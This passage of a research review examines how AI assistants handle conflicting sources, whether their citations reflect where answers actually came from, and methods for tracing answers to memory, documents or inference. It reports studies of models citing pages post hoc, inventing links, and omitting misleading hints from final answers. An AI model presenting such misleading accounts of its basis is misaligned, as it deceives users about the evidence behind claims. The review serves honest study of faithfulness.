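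Ashkinaze and colleagues repeated the test with two models, this time saying that the model had searched the web and found the figure itself. The results were similar, which weakens the objection that the models had good reason to doubt a user's second-hand account of the websites. Still, a low truth score is less damning than it sounds. Many questions were obscure, such as the share of Americans who gave a particular survey answer in 1973, and a model can't tell whether a figure improves on its guess without other knowledge of the subject.

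The experiment didn't vary the age of the sources, so it doesn't show whether models give less weight to old ones. The newest model it tested was GPT-5. Jhang's comparison of "someone said" with a plain statement found that some newer models respond to how a claim is introduced, but that isn't the same as telling a reliable website from an unreliable one.

GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers in Ashkinaze and colleagues' test, while GPT-5.5 abandoned 89% of its correct medical answers when given outdated documents. The tests differ in many ways, but an especially relevant one is that the false figures in the first were at most half or at least double the true values, while the outdated recommendations had once been official advice and probably agreed with much of what the models had read in training. An outdated claim can therefore be harder for a model to reject than an invented one.

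### How users want the conflict settled

Ashkinaze and colleagues also surveyed 299 US adults who had used AI chatbots, matched to the population on age and sex. After a short explanation of how a web page can conflict with a chatbot's first answer, participants rated three principles from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The figures for the first principle come only from the 144 people in the second round, because the researchers had found a wording problem in the example for that principle.

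| Principle | Average agreement | Share above the midpoint | Share who would trust a chatbot less for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answer more for a more reliable source | 8.09 | 96% | 83% |
| Change it more when the source brings it closer to the truth | 7.90 | 93% | 88% |
| Keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it | 7.62 | 84% | 74% |

People want chatbots to weigh sources, which is nearly the opposite of telling them to follow whatever document the software supplies. But the last two principles are easier to endorse than to follow, because the survey's examples told participants which answer was right. An assistant that remembers a fee of $80 and finds a page that lists $60 isn't told which is right. It may have learned about a recent increase that the page doesn't show, or it may be remembering another country's fee.

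None of the questions participants rated included a third option, in which the chatbot reports the disagreement. When the assistant can't settle the conflict, the traveller would be better off knowing both figures and where each came from, since the consulate can quickly say which applies.

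## Do citations show where an answer came from?

An assistant with web search usually attaches links to its answer. A traveller who reads "The visa costs $60" beside a link to the consulate's page will probably assume that the page lists $60 and that the assistant got the figure there. Researchers distinguish *citation support*, which means that the cited page backs the claim, from *citation faithfulness*, which also requires that the page caused the model to make the claim. An assistant could recall $60 from training and then link to a page that happens to agree.

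### Scoring support

To measure citation support, a tester splits an answer into single claims, fetches the page cited for each one, and decides whether the page supports it. Audits often cover thousands of claims, so researchers mostly use software and check a sample by hand. One option is an *entailment model*, which takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A page that lists a $60 visa fee implies "a visa costs $60", but neither implies nor contradicts "a visa takes ten working days". Many recent audits use a general-purpose language model instead.

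Testers often calculate two scores:

precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

recall = claims with full support ÷ all claims

Suppose an assistant makes four claims about a visa and cites one page for each of three of them. If two of those pages support the claims they are cited for, the assistant's citation precision is 2/3 and its citation recall is 2/4.

The judge's instructions strongly affect the results. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research assistants, tells the judge that a relevant title is enough to accept a reference when no quotation is available. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as unsupported if the judge is uncertain.

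Partial support makes citation accuracy even harder to measure. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations that three models made to real biomedical papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37% of cases and partly supported it in 47%, so the support rate is 37% or 84%, depending on whether partial support counts. In the other 16%, the model had cited the wrong paper. That share fell to 11% when an Opus model graded the citations instead of a GLM model.

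### How often cited pages support the claims

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang studied generative search engines, which answer queries in prose with links. They found that the cited pages fully supported roughly half of the sentences in the answers (recounted in Abbas, Zia and Windridge, *Cited but Unused*, 2026).

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism set eight AI search tools a different task. It gave them excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results. But according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools were bad at declining to answer when they couldn't do so accurately. They also made up links and cited copies of articles on other sites. Paid versions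 gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published a larger test, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The journalists found major problems with attribution in 31% of the answers, where it was missing, misleading or incorrect (EBU, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025).

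By 2026, most links in AI models' answers worked, but the linked pages often didn't support the claims. Onweller and colleagues gave 130 research questions to 14 models, 11 of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For those 11, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic. But only 39% of GPT-5 Mini's claims and 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's matched the facts on the linked page, with the other nine models in between.

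More searching made this worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar steps) from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. They suggest that models mix up facts when combining many sources. The scoring may also contribute, because the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A longer report could therefore lose points for general remarks the citation wasn't meant to cover.

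Two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, found very different rates of unsupported claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) collected overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11% of them. Oumi, an AI company working for the *New York Times*, found no support for 33% of 4,876 claims, as Webb reports in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (2026).

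Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that Google says don't represent what people search for. Google also said the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Oumi compared each claim only with the passages that Google had linked to, plus the page's title and address, so a claim with support elsewhere on the page could count as unsupported. Oumi judged the claims with its own product, which its staff had checked by hand on a small sample. The 11% figure is probably a better guide to everyday searches, and the 33% figure to obscure facts.

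When an answer makes several claims, even a modest rate of unsupported claims leaves a large share of answers without full support. Oumi's overviews contained about three claims each. If each claim independently had a 67% chance of being supported, only 30% of the overviews (0.67³) would be fully supported. The actual figure was 39% for overviews that were both correct and fully supported, although 91% answered the question correctly. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a similar contrast from a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, while 50% to 90% of whole responses from seven models weren't fully supported.

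Answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. Oumi compared Google's overviews on 158 questions before and after the move from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, but the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported by their citations also fell, from 52% to 38%. One possible explanation is that the stronger model recalled more answers and relied less on the pages, but Webb couldn't see what text Google gave the model.

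Everyday chats show a similar mixture. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran 1,000 of the users' prompts through the companies' APIs. The citation right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. Some claims were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% were supported by a page that the search returned but the answer never cited.

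Amani and colleagues found no support for at least 15% to 20% of claims on any page they checked, and they suspect that many of these claims came from the models' training. On ChatGPT, such claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by their own citation. Some pages may have changed between the conversation and the check, which would make a few sound citations appear not to support their claims.

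These audits measure only whether the cited page supports the claim. Even when it does, the model may have written the claim from memory.

### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. It is *faithful* if, in addition, the document was among those the software gave the model and had a causal effect on the statement.

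Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model receives one document that says the capital is Berlin and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already knows the answer, writes "Berlin", and then finds a document to support it, the citation is unfaithful, though the text is exactly the same. Wallat and colleagues call this second process *post-rationalisation*. A model doing this might also cite the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", which would make the citation wrong as well as unfaithful.

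To look for this behaviour, they tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, had trained to cite documents. They took short phrases that the model had cited in its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted each into another document without any explanation, and asked the question again. In answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, and 57% of the time if it was a relevant one that the model hadn't cited before.

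*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) provides similar evidence from the internal workings of a model with 8 billion parameters. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, the model chose citations by shallow cues, in a process that ran in parallel with producing the answer.

### Moving a citation with four words

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the pasting test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger passage was still there.

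They also added a control that the original test lacked. A model might cite the altered passage even without the pasted words, so they calculated

effect = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | no words added).

In their main test, they added the words to a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited for that claim, so the second term was zero by design. The effect was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a fourth that used other web pages.

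The control mattered more when the researchers added words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the added words and 100% of the time without them, so the high rate doesn't show that the added words caused the citations.

These results show that a few matching words can determine which passage a model cites. They don't show that the original answer came from memory, since the model may have learned Ledger's name from the Ledger passage before citing the cartoon. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, because they had told the model to use only the supplied passages and the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words.

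### Rewarding correct answers

Developers now train some search assistants with *reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards*, which rewards a model when its final answer matches a known correct answer. This might teach a model to rely on what it reads, and so to cite more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such systems, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. This let them compare each system's rate with the original model's.

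Training didn't noticeably improve the citations. The rates for Search-R1 and ReSearch ranged from 1.6 percentage points lower than the original model's to 4.3 points higher, and no difference was statistically significant. R-Search's rates were higher, and therefore worse, on all four sets of questions, though only the 3.0-point increase on the web pages was significant. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points but could have missed a smaller one.

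This result makes sense because none of the three training methods rewarded a model for citing the right passage. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding such a reward by pasting words into an uncited passage during training and penalising the model if its citation moves. They turned off the systems' own searching and gave every model the same five passages, so the systems might cite differently when they choose what to read. The result also may not apply to the much larger assistants of late 2026.

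### Changing the fact in every passage

Abbas and colleagues tested whether a model's answer came from the passages it was given or from its memory. They gave a model a question and five passages, then looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both its answer and the passages but not in the question. They replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original number must have used memory, because that number no longer appeared in anything it had been given. The researchers discarded the 19% to 24% of cases where the new answer contained neither number.

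When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 and cited them, so its citation was faithful even though its answer was wrong. When the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model gave the correct year, 1977, and still cited three passages.

The main test used 800 questions for each of six open models.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
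|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, though the differences between the largest three could be due to chance. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama's rate was almost twice that of a Qwen model of similar size. The four larger models cited passages about as often for recalled claims as for others, so a citation gave almost no clue to where the claim came from.

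The rate also depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when they changed a year by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for the usual change of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. It is reasonable for a model to reject a date that is two centuries off, so the experiment partly measures resistance to implausible pages. The smallest change is closest to an ordinary conflict, such as when a model recalls a price of $60 and a page lists $80.

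Some answers noted the conflict. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B gave that date but added that it might be "an error in the provided information". About a quarter of this model's answers included both values and an objection to the source, while answers from the smaller Qwen models almost never did. The main results count these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

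Small details of the test had a large effect. At first, the researchers didn't edit the titles, so a model could read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Once they edited the titles, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The rates could be higher or lower for a leading assistant, which has learned far more than any of these models but may also follow its sources better. The rates also come from cases where the page and the model's memory disagree. In ordinary use the two often agree, and then either could have produced the answer.

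### Why support checks miss recalled claims

A support check can't identify a post-rationalised citation in ordinary use, because the page does support the claim. Abbas and colleagues also tried entailment models on their edited passages. The main entailment model had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.55 across the six models, which is no better than chance. They give the same explanation, that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer.

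That explanation doesn't fully fit the experiment. The researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so none of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 recalled claims matched its cited passage, while 96.5% of the cited claims it drew from the passages did. Comparing the number in each claim with those in its cited passage would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Yet the entailment model gave the recalled claims higher support scores on average.

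The chance-level score therefore also reflects a weakness in the checker. Three other entailment models did little better. In audits that use such models, a page that lists $80 could pass as support for "$60".

### Detecting recalled claims

Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways to tell recalled claims from those based on the passages.

| What the methods measure | Number of methods | Average AUROC |
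|---|---|---|
| How the passages change the model's probabilities at the disputed number | 2 | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change across the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67–0.70 |
| How much individual passages contribute to the claim | 4 | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim, or whether the model favours it over memory | 2 | 0.46–0.51 |

One of the two best methods runs the model with and without the passages and compares its uncertainty just before it writes the number. It measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next piece of text. Suppose that without the page, a model gives eight possible fees equal probability. Its entropy is 3 bits, and it falls almost to zero when the page supplies the fee. If the model had firmly learned "$60", its entropy would be near zero with or without the page. A large drop therefore suggests that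 the number came from the page.

But this mostly measures what the model had memorized, which may not be what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number for 220 of the claims without any passages. When the passages gave a false number, the model repeated it for 191 of those claims and gave the original number for only 29. The method's AUROC on these 220 claims was only 0.65.

The 0.79 figure is also optimistic because the researchers specified which number the method should examine. When the method checked every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

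Claims recalled from memory are also rare enough that most of a detector's warnings would be wrong. Suppose 82 of 1,000 claims are recalled, as with Qwen2.5-7B, and the detector catches 60% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It would flag 49 recalled claims and 184 others, so only 21% of its warnings would be right.

Whether such warnings are worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let a false warning cost 1 and a missed recalled claim cost c. If a fraction p of warnings are right, each warning saves pc on average and costs 1 − p, so warnings help only when

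p > 1/(1 + c).

If a false warning is as bad as a missed claim, flagging helps only when more than half of the warnings are right. The highest share for any of the six models was 45%. If a missed claim is three times as bad, more than 25% of the warnings have to be right, and flagging would reduce the weighted total of mistakes by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B but by no more than 7.4% for the others. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector isn't accurate enough to use.

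It also needs word probabilities with and without the passages, which developers of leading closed models don't provide. The comparison didn't include methods that read a model's internal activity, which might distinguish knowledge from use.

### What the reader loses

If a cited page supports the claim, it is equally good evidence whether or not the model used it to produce the answer. The traveller can open the page, see who runs it, and check the fee and its date. If it is the consulate's current fee page, whether the model used it makes little difference to the traveller.

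The loss is greater when a search returns pages that disagree and the model cites one because it matches what the model remembers. Suppose a search finds five pages. If the fee is still $60, all five list $60. If it has gone up, each page independently has a 30% chance of still listing the old fee. In that case, a model that picks one page before seeing the fees will find the old fee 30% of the time, while a model that remembers $60 and looks for any page that agrees will find one 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

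Suppose the traveller initially thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the fee is still $60. Seeing $60 on a page that the model picked in advance should raise this to 87%. If the model picked the page because it agreed with the model's answer, the chance should rise only to 71%. Web pages often copy each other, so the real difference may be smaller. Abbas and colleagues' experiment changed the number in every passage, so it doesn't show how often models pick pages this way.

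Opening the link doesn't solve this problem. The cited page lists $60, as the assistant claimed, and the traveller would have to search again to find the other pages that list $80. Complex legal or medical documents are even harder to check. Wallat and colleagues warn that readers may struggle to judge whether such a source supports the claim. These readers depend more on the model having used the document properly.

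An unfaithful citation can also become wrong later. If the assistant takes the fee from the consulate's page, its answer should change when the page does. If it recalls $60 and merely adds a link to the page, it may go on giving $60 after the consulate changes the fee on the page to $80. The citation would pass a support audit done before the change. After the change, travellers will see the error only if they open the link.

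Recalling a fact before finding a page isn't always bad. If the assistant remembers $60 and the first page it opens also lists $60, the traveller has two pieces of evidence, unless the model learned the fee from an older copy of that page. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or give no citation. But leaving out the link would take away something the traveller could check. Writing "I remember a fee of $60, and the consulate's page agrees" would be more useful, but only if the system can detect that the figure came from memory.

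## Can an answer be traced to memory, a document or inference?

An assistant needs some evidence that a figure came from memory before it can honestly write "I remember a fee of $60." Researchers have looked for such evidence in models' internal activations and in their training text. They have also trained models to name their sources, and asked models where an answer came from.

### Reading the source from activations

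Abbas and colleagues' best detectors used word probabilities, which mostly showed what a model had memorised. A probe, like the drift probe, reads the model's activations instead and might show which source the model used. Researchers need answers of known origin to train one.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, got such answers by contradicting the model. They first found out what a model had learned, such as that Elvis Presley was a citizen of the USA. Then they gave it the statement "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan" and asked again. They counted "Japan" as an answer from context and "the USA" as one from memory, and discarded anything else. Their probe told the two apart up to 87% of the time on kinds of fact it hadn't seen in training, where guessing would score 50%. That figure is the best result across several models and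 many layers, so it overstates how well the method typically works.

In all of these examples the two sources disagreed. The probe may therefore have learned how models settle a conflict, which is a different matter from where an ordinary answer comes from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built examples in which only one source was available:

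1. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and picked up to three names from each passage.
2. They used three different prompts to test whether the model could produce each name without the passage.
3. If any prompt worked, a second model deleted that name from the passage, so the first model had to recall it.
4. If none worked, the name stayed in the passage and the second model deleted a different one, so that both kinds of passage had something missing.
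5. The second model added a cue such as "The [description] is called", and the researchers saved the first model's activations as it completed the sentence.

This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On articles kept out of training, a simple probe of the activations at the start of the answer had an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92. A classifier given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording only partly indicated the answer's source.

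The probe also reached 92% to almost 100% accuracy on two other sets of questions without retraining. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every question in one set came with a passage containing the answer, and no question in the other set came with a passage. A detector that only checked for a passage would also have done well.

Brink and colleagues also ran harder tests, in which they paired facts a model had learned with unrelated passages. The probe classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory, so it wasn't just detecting that a passage was present. But its score fell to 0.724 when the unrelated passage happened to contain the words of the answer. This could easily happen with a traveller's assistant, for example if it recalls a $60 visa fee and opens a page that lists $60 for a different visa.

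The probe's results are hardest to check in the most common case, where the answer is in both the model's memory and the passage. The probe attributed 87% of these answers to the passage. The researchers take this as a sign that models rely more on the passage than on memory, but they had no independent record of which source the models used.

Developers would need to build new training examples and a new probe for each model, and outsiders can't run a probe on a closed model. The researchers also excluded numbers and dates, so nobody knows how well this probe would work on a fee. Its only two labels are memory and context, and neither fits a fee that the model worked out from a 2020 figure. Errors also add up over a long answer. If errors are independent, a probe that is right about 92% of the time labels all ten claims in an answer correctly only 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰).

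### Matching an answer to training text

Even a perfect probe would show only that the answer came from memory. The traveller would still not know which page the model learned the fee from, or how old that page was.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for an answer's wording in the training text of Ai2's Olmo models. Ai2 publishes all of that text, which totals 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so it can find the longest exact match for any part of an answer without reading the whole collection. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks them with BM25, a standard keyword-matching score.

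The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer and runs on one server with 40 terabytes of fast storage. In one example, Olmo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool displayed training documents containing the same words. Most documents from the main stage of training include the original page's web address, so a user can judge the source.

A match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model might have learned the same fact from many other pages, or put common words together in an order someone had already used. A search for "$60" would also miss a page that says "sixty dollars", even if the model learned the fee there. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the answer, evidence for it or citations.

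Small changes in wording can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables and functions. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's ranking score was 30 to 45 points below a rival tool's, because each new name broke a long match into short ones that many documents shared.

### Estimating which documents mattered

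Influence methods are meant to measure cause directly. A document's influence on an answer is how much the answer's probability would change if the document were left out of training. Retraining the model without the document would test this, but it takes far too much computation to do for every answer. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 hours of processor time to check its estimates by retraining.

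Researchers therefore use an approximation. Let L(z) measure how badly the model predicts a text z. Its gradient, ∇L(z), describes how L(z) changes as each of the model's parameters changes. If a training document d and a question-and-answer pair q have similar gradients, then training on d also makes the answer in q more likely. The estimate is

influence(d, q) ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d),

where H adjusts for the fact that the model is more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others.

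Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a version of this to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages in its training set. Even with compressed gradients, the index took up 87 terabytes. To test the results, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage the method had selected and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

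| How the researchers chose passages | Average rise in the answer's probability | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | 2.11 points | 52% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.83 points | 85% |

The passages that most affect an answer often do not state it. When the model correctly placed the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, the most influential passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When it gave a person's native language as Dutch, the top passage said only that the person was born in Amsterdam. An answer that looks like recall can therefore be closer to a guess from a name or birthplace, even if the model wrote out no reasoning. Chang and colleagues found that the passages that affected an answer and the passages that stated it overlapped more as models grew and trained for longer.

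Answers are also harder to trace when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a model on invented facts, so that only their own documents could have taught it the answers. When one document stated each fact, an influence method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, TRAK's top 50 results included fewer than 10% of them. A visa fee that dozens of travel sites repeat is more like the second case.

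One reason is that only a few words in a document carry the fact, and averaging over the whole document hides their effect. Another is that the usual gradient multiplies each word's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the model has learned the fee so well that p = 0.99, the contribution shrinks to a hundredth. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only each document's highest-scoring words, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

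Different methods also identify different training documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of scoring training documents on seven models. Methods of the same type agreed moderately well, but gradient methods, keyword methods and methods based on the model's internal states agreed little with each other. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, say that identifying which training data shaped an output is still a fundamental open problem.

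All of this requires the training text, and influence estimates based on gradients also require the model's weights. Outsiders have neither for the leading closed assistants. They can search the web for a phrase, but finding it doesn't show that the developer trained on that page. A developer could run a tool like OLMoTrace on its own data and show users the results. Even then, the date of a matching document might mislead, because new web crawls contain copies of old text.

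### Training models to name their sources

*Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2023) argued that models should point users to the training data behind their claims. The cited text would only have to support the claim, even if it wasn't what caused the model to make it.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small model could name the training document behind its answer, using 100,000 documents about invented people. They gave each document an identifier, trained the model on the labelled text, and then taught it to answer questions and add the identifier. When the model answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time. To get this result, they had to repeat the identifier after every sentence, which made the training text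 about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary English. Putting the identifier once at the end of each document worked only if the model also recited the rest of the document before naming it.

Citing real documents proved harder. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, with titles as identifiers. When they only added each title to its document, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the right paper in 2.4% of its citations on science questions. The figure rose to 32.6% when they also trained the model on generated text that restated the facts in many forms and linked facts to titles and titles to facts. GPT-4.1, which had none of that training, scored 93 out of 100 for the accuracy of its science answers, with GPT-4.1 itself as the judge, but none of its citations matched the source paper.

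The extra text was seven times as long as the original documents. At that ratio, a developer would have to add about 32 trillion tokens to Olmo's 4.6 trillion. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources that developers consider reliable. For an assistant that answers travel questions, these could include consulates' pages. Both studies used names or titles as identifiers, but a developer could include a date.

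About two-thirds of the science citations were still wrong after the extra training. Even a correct citation wouldn't prove that the model had learned the fact from that document. The model generates the title too, and could have picked it because it fits the answer, as with post-rationalised links.

### Training models not to remember

Another way to settle where an answer came from is to remove one possible source, the model's memory of facts about named things. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. A model can still learn grammar and common sense from such text, but it can't learn that a particular country charges $60 for a visa, because the country's name is missing. When someone asks a question, software swaps the names for placeholders,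 then puts the names back in the answer.

The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in this respect. These results are for models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens in the first two rows and 10 billion in the other two.

| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled with no document | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| Same set of facts, with a document | 38.9% | 45.6% |
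| Questions answered correctly with a search tool | 38.2% | 44.9% |
| Answers without support when using the tool | 21.5% | 13.2% |

If such a model names a fee, the figure very probably came from a document, the user or a calculation based on these, which helps with disclosure. The model also used the documents better. But it can answer almost nothing about named people or places when search is off, and it would have no memory of an $80 fee to compare with an outdated page that lists $60. The researchers trained small models separately for each test, so it isn't clear what a leading assistant would gain or lose.

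### Asking the model where its answer came from

The easiest method is to ask the assistant what its answer was based on, which requires no access to its weights or training data. However, its reply may not describe how it actually produced the answer.

As a model reads and writes, it saves intermediate results for each piece of text and uses them to continue. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered these results after four open models had answered a question, then asked each model whether the answer came from the document or its own knowledge. Changing or removing the saved results for the document never changed the reply. But when they swapped in the results for the question and answer from another run with identical wording, every reply they could test switched to match that run.

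The models' replies therefore depended on something they had stored while answering, rather than on a fresh comparison between the answer and the document. This is mildly encouraging, because a record made at that point could be accurate. But on the two smaller models, the researchers could reverse at least 98.9% of the replies by adjusting the stored results. The paper doesn't establish how often models' reports are right in general.

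Models do better when the conversation contains the evidence. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to say whether they had produced a word or the researchers had shown it to them. Every model was right about all of its own words, which were still in the conversation. Accuracy on the words they had been shown varied. In one version of the test, Llama 3.3 70B got all of these right and the smaller Gemma 3 12B only 48%, mostly because it had misread the words.

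### Whether stated reasoning names the cause

Researchers test whether the reasoning a model writes before answering shows what its answer is based on. They add a misleading hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 hint-influenced answers from 12 open reasoning models.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of influenced answers |
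|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in almost 88% of cases, but in their final answers in only about a third. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a gap in the same direction, though its estimate of the size is rough because it counted keywords. These rates may not apply to ordinary sources, because a model may have learned to omit an improper hint from its answer, but there is no similar reason for it to omit a consulate's web page.

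*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) is closer to the traveller's problem, because it tested models when a supplied text conflicted with their memory. When a model gave opposite answers to the same question on different runs, its written reasoning was almost as similar between the two runs as when the answers agreed, and only the source it credited at the end changed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly with its answer. For the other models, a reader could learn little from the explanation about why the model had followed the supplied text on one run and its memory on another.

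None of these experiments asked models to report that they had inferred something. If an assistant writes "$50 in 2020 plus 3% a year gives about $60", the traveller can check the arithmetic, but the model may have recalled $60 first and then found a calculation that fits.

### What an assistant can truthfully say

The software around a model can log each search, page and file. This makes some statements about basis much easier to check than others.

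| Statement | What could confirm it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "I searched and found this page, which lists $60" | The search log and the copy of the page that the model received | Whether the model took the figure from the page |
| "This is the figure in your budget file" | A comparison with the file | Whether the figure in the file is right |
| "This is the 2020 fee plus 3% a year" | Redoing the sum and finding the 2020 fee | Whether the model reached the figure this way |
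| "I haven't looked this up" | A log with no searches | Whether the model recalled, estimated or invented the figure |
| "I recall this from training" | No record that a user can open | Whether there was any such fee in the training text |

Businesses that build on a search service don't always get these logs, as Chen and colleagues found.

An assistant that says "I recall this from training" is inferring where its answer came from, and the best support for that inference is ruling out other sources. If the log contains no search, and the fee appears nowhere in the user's messages, the files or the developer's hidden instructions, then the figure must have come from the model. But the model might have guessed it from the fees of neighbouring countries rather than recalled it. The assistant can avoid that problem by saying "I haven't looked this up, and it may be out of date", which still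 gives the traveller a reason to check. A developer could also have software write such statements from the log, so that they don't depend on the model's own account.

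## Do visible sources lead people to trust an answer or to check it?

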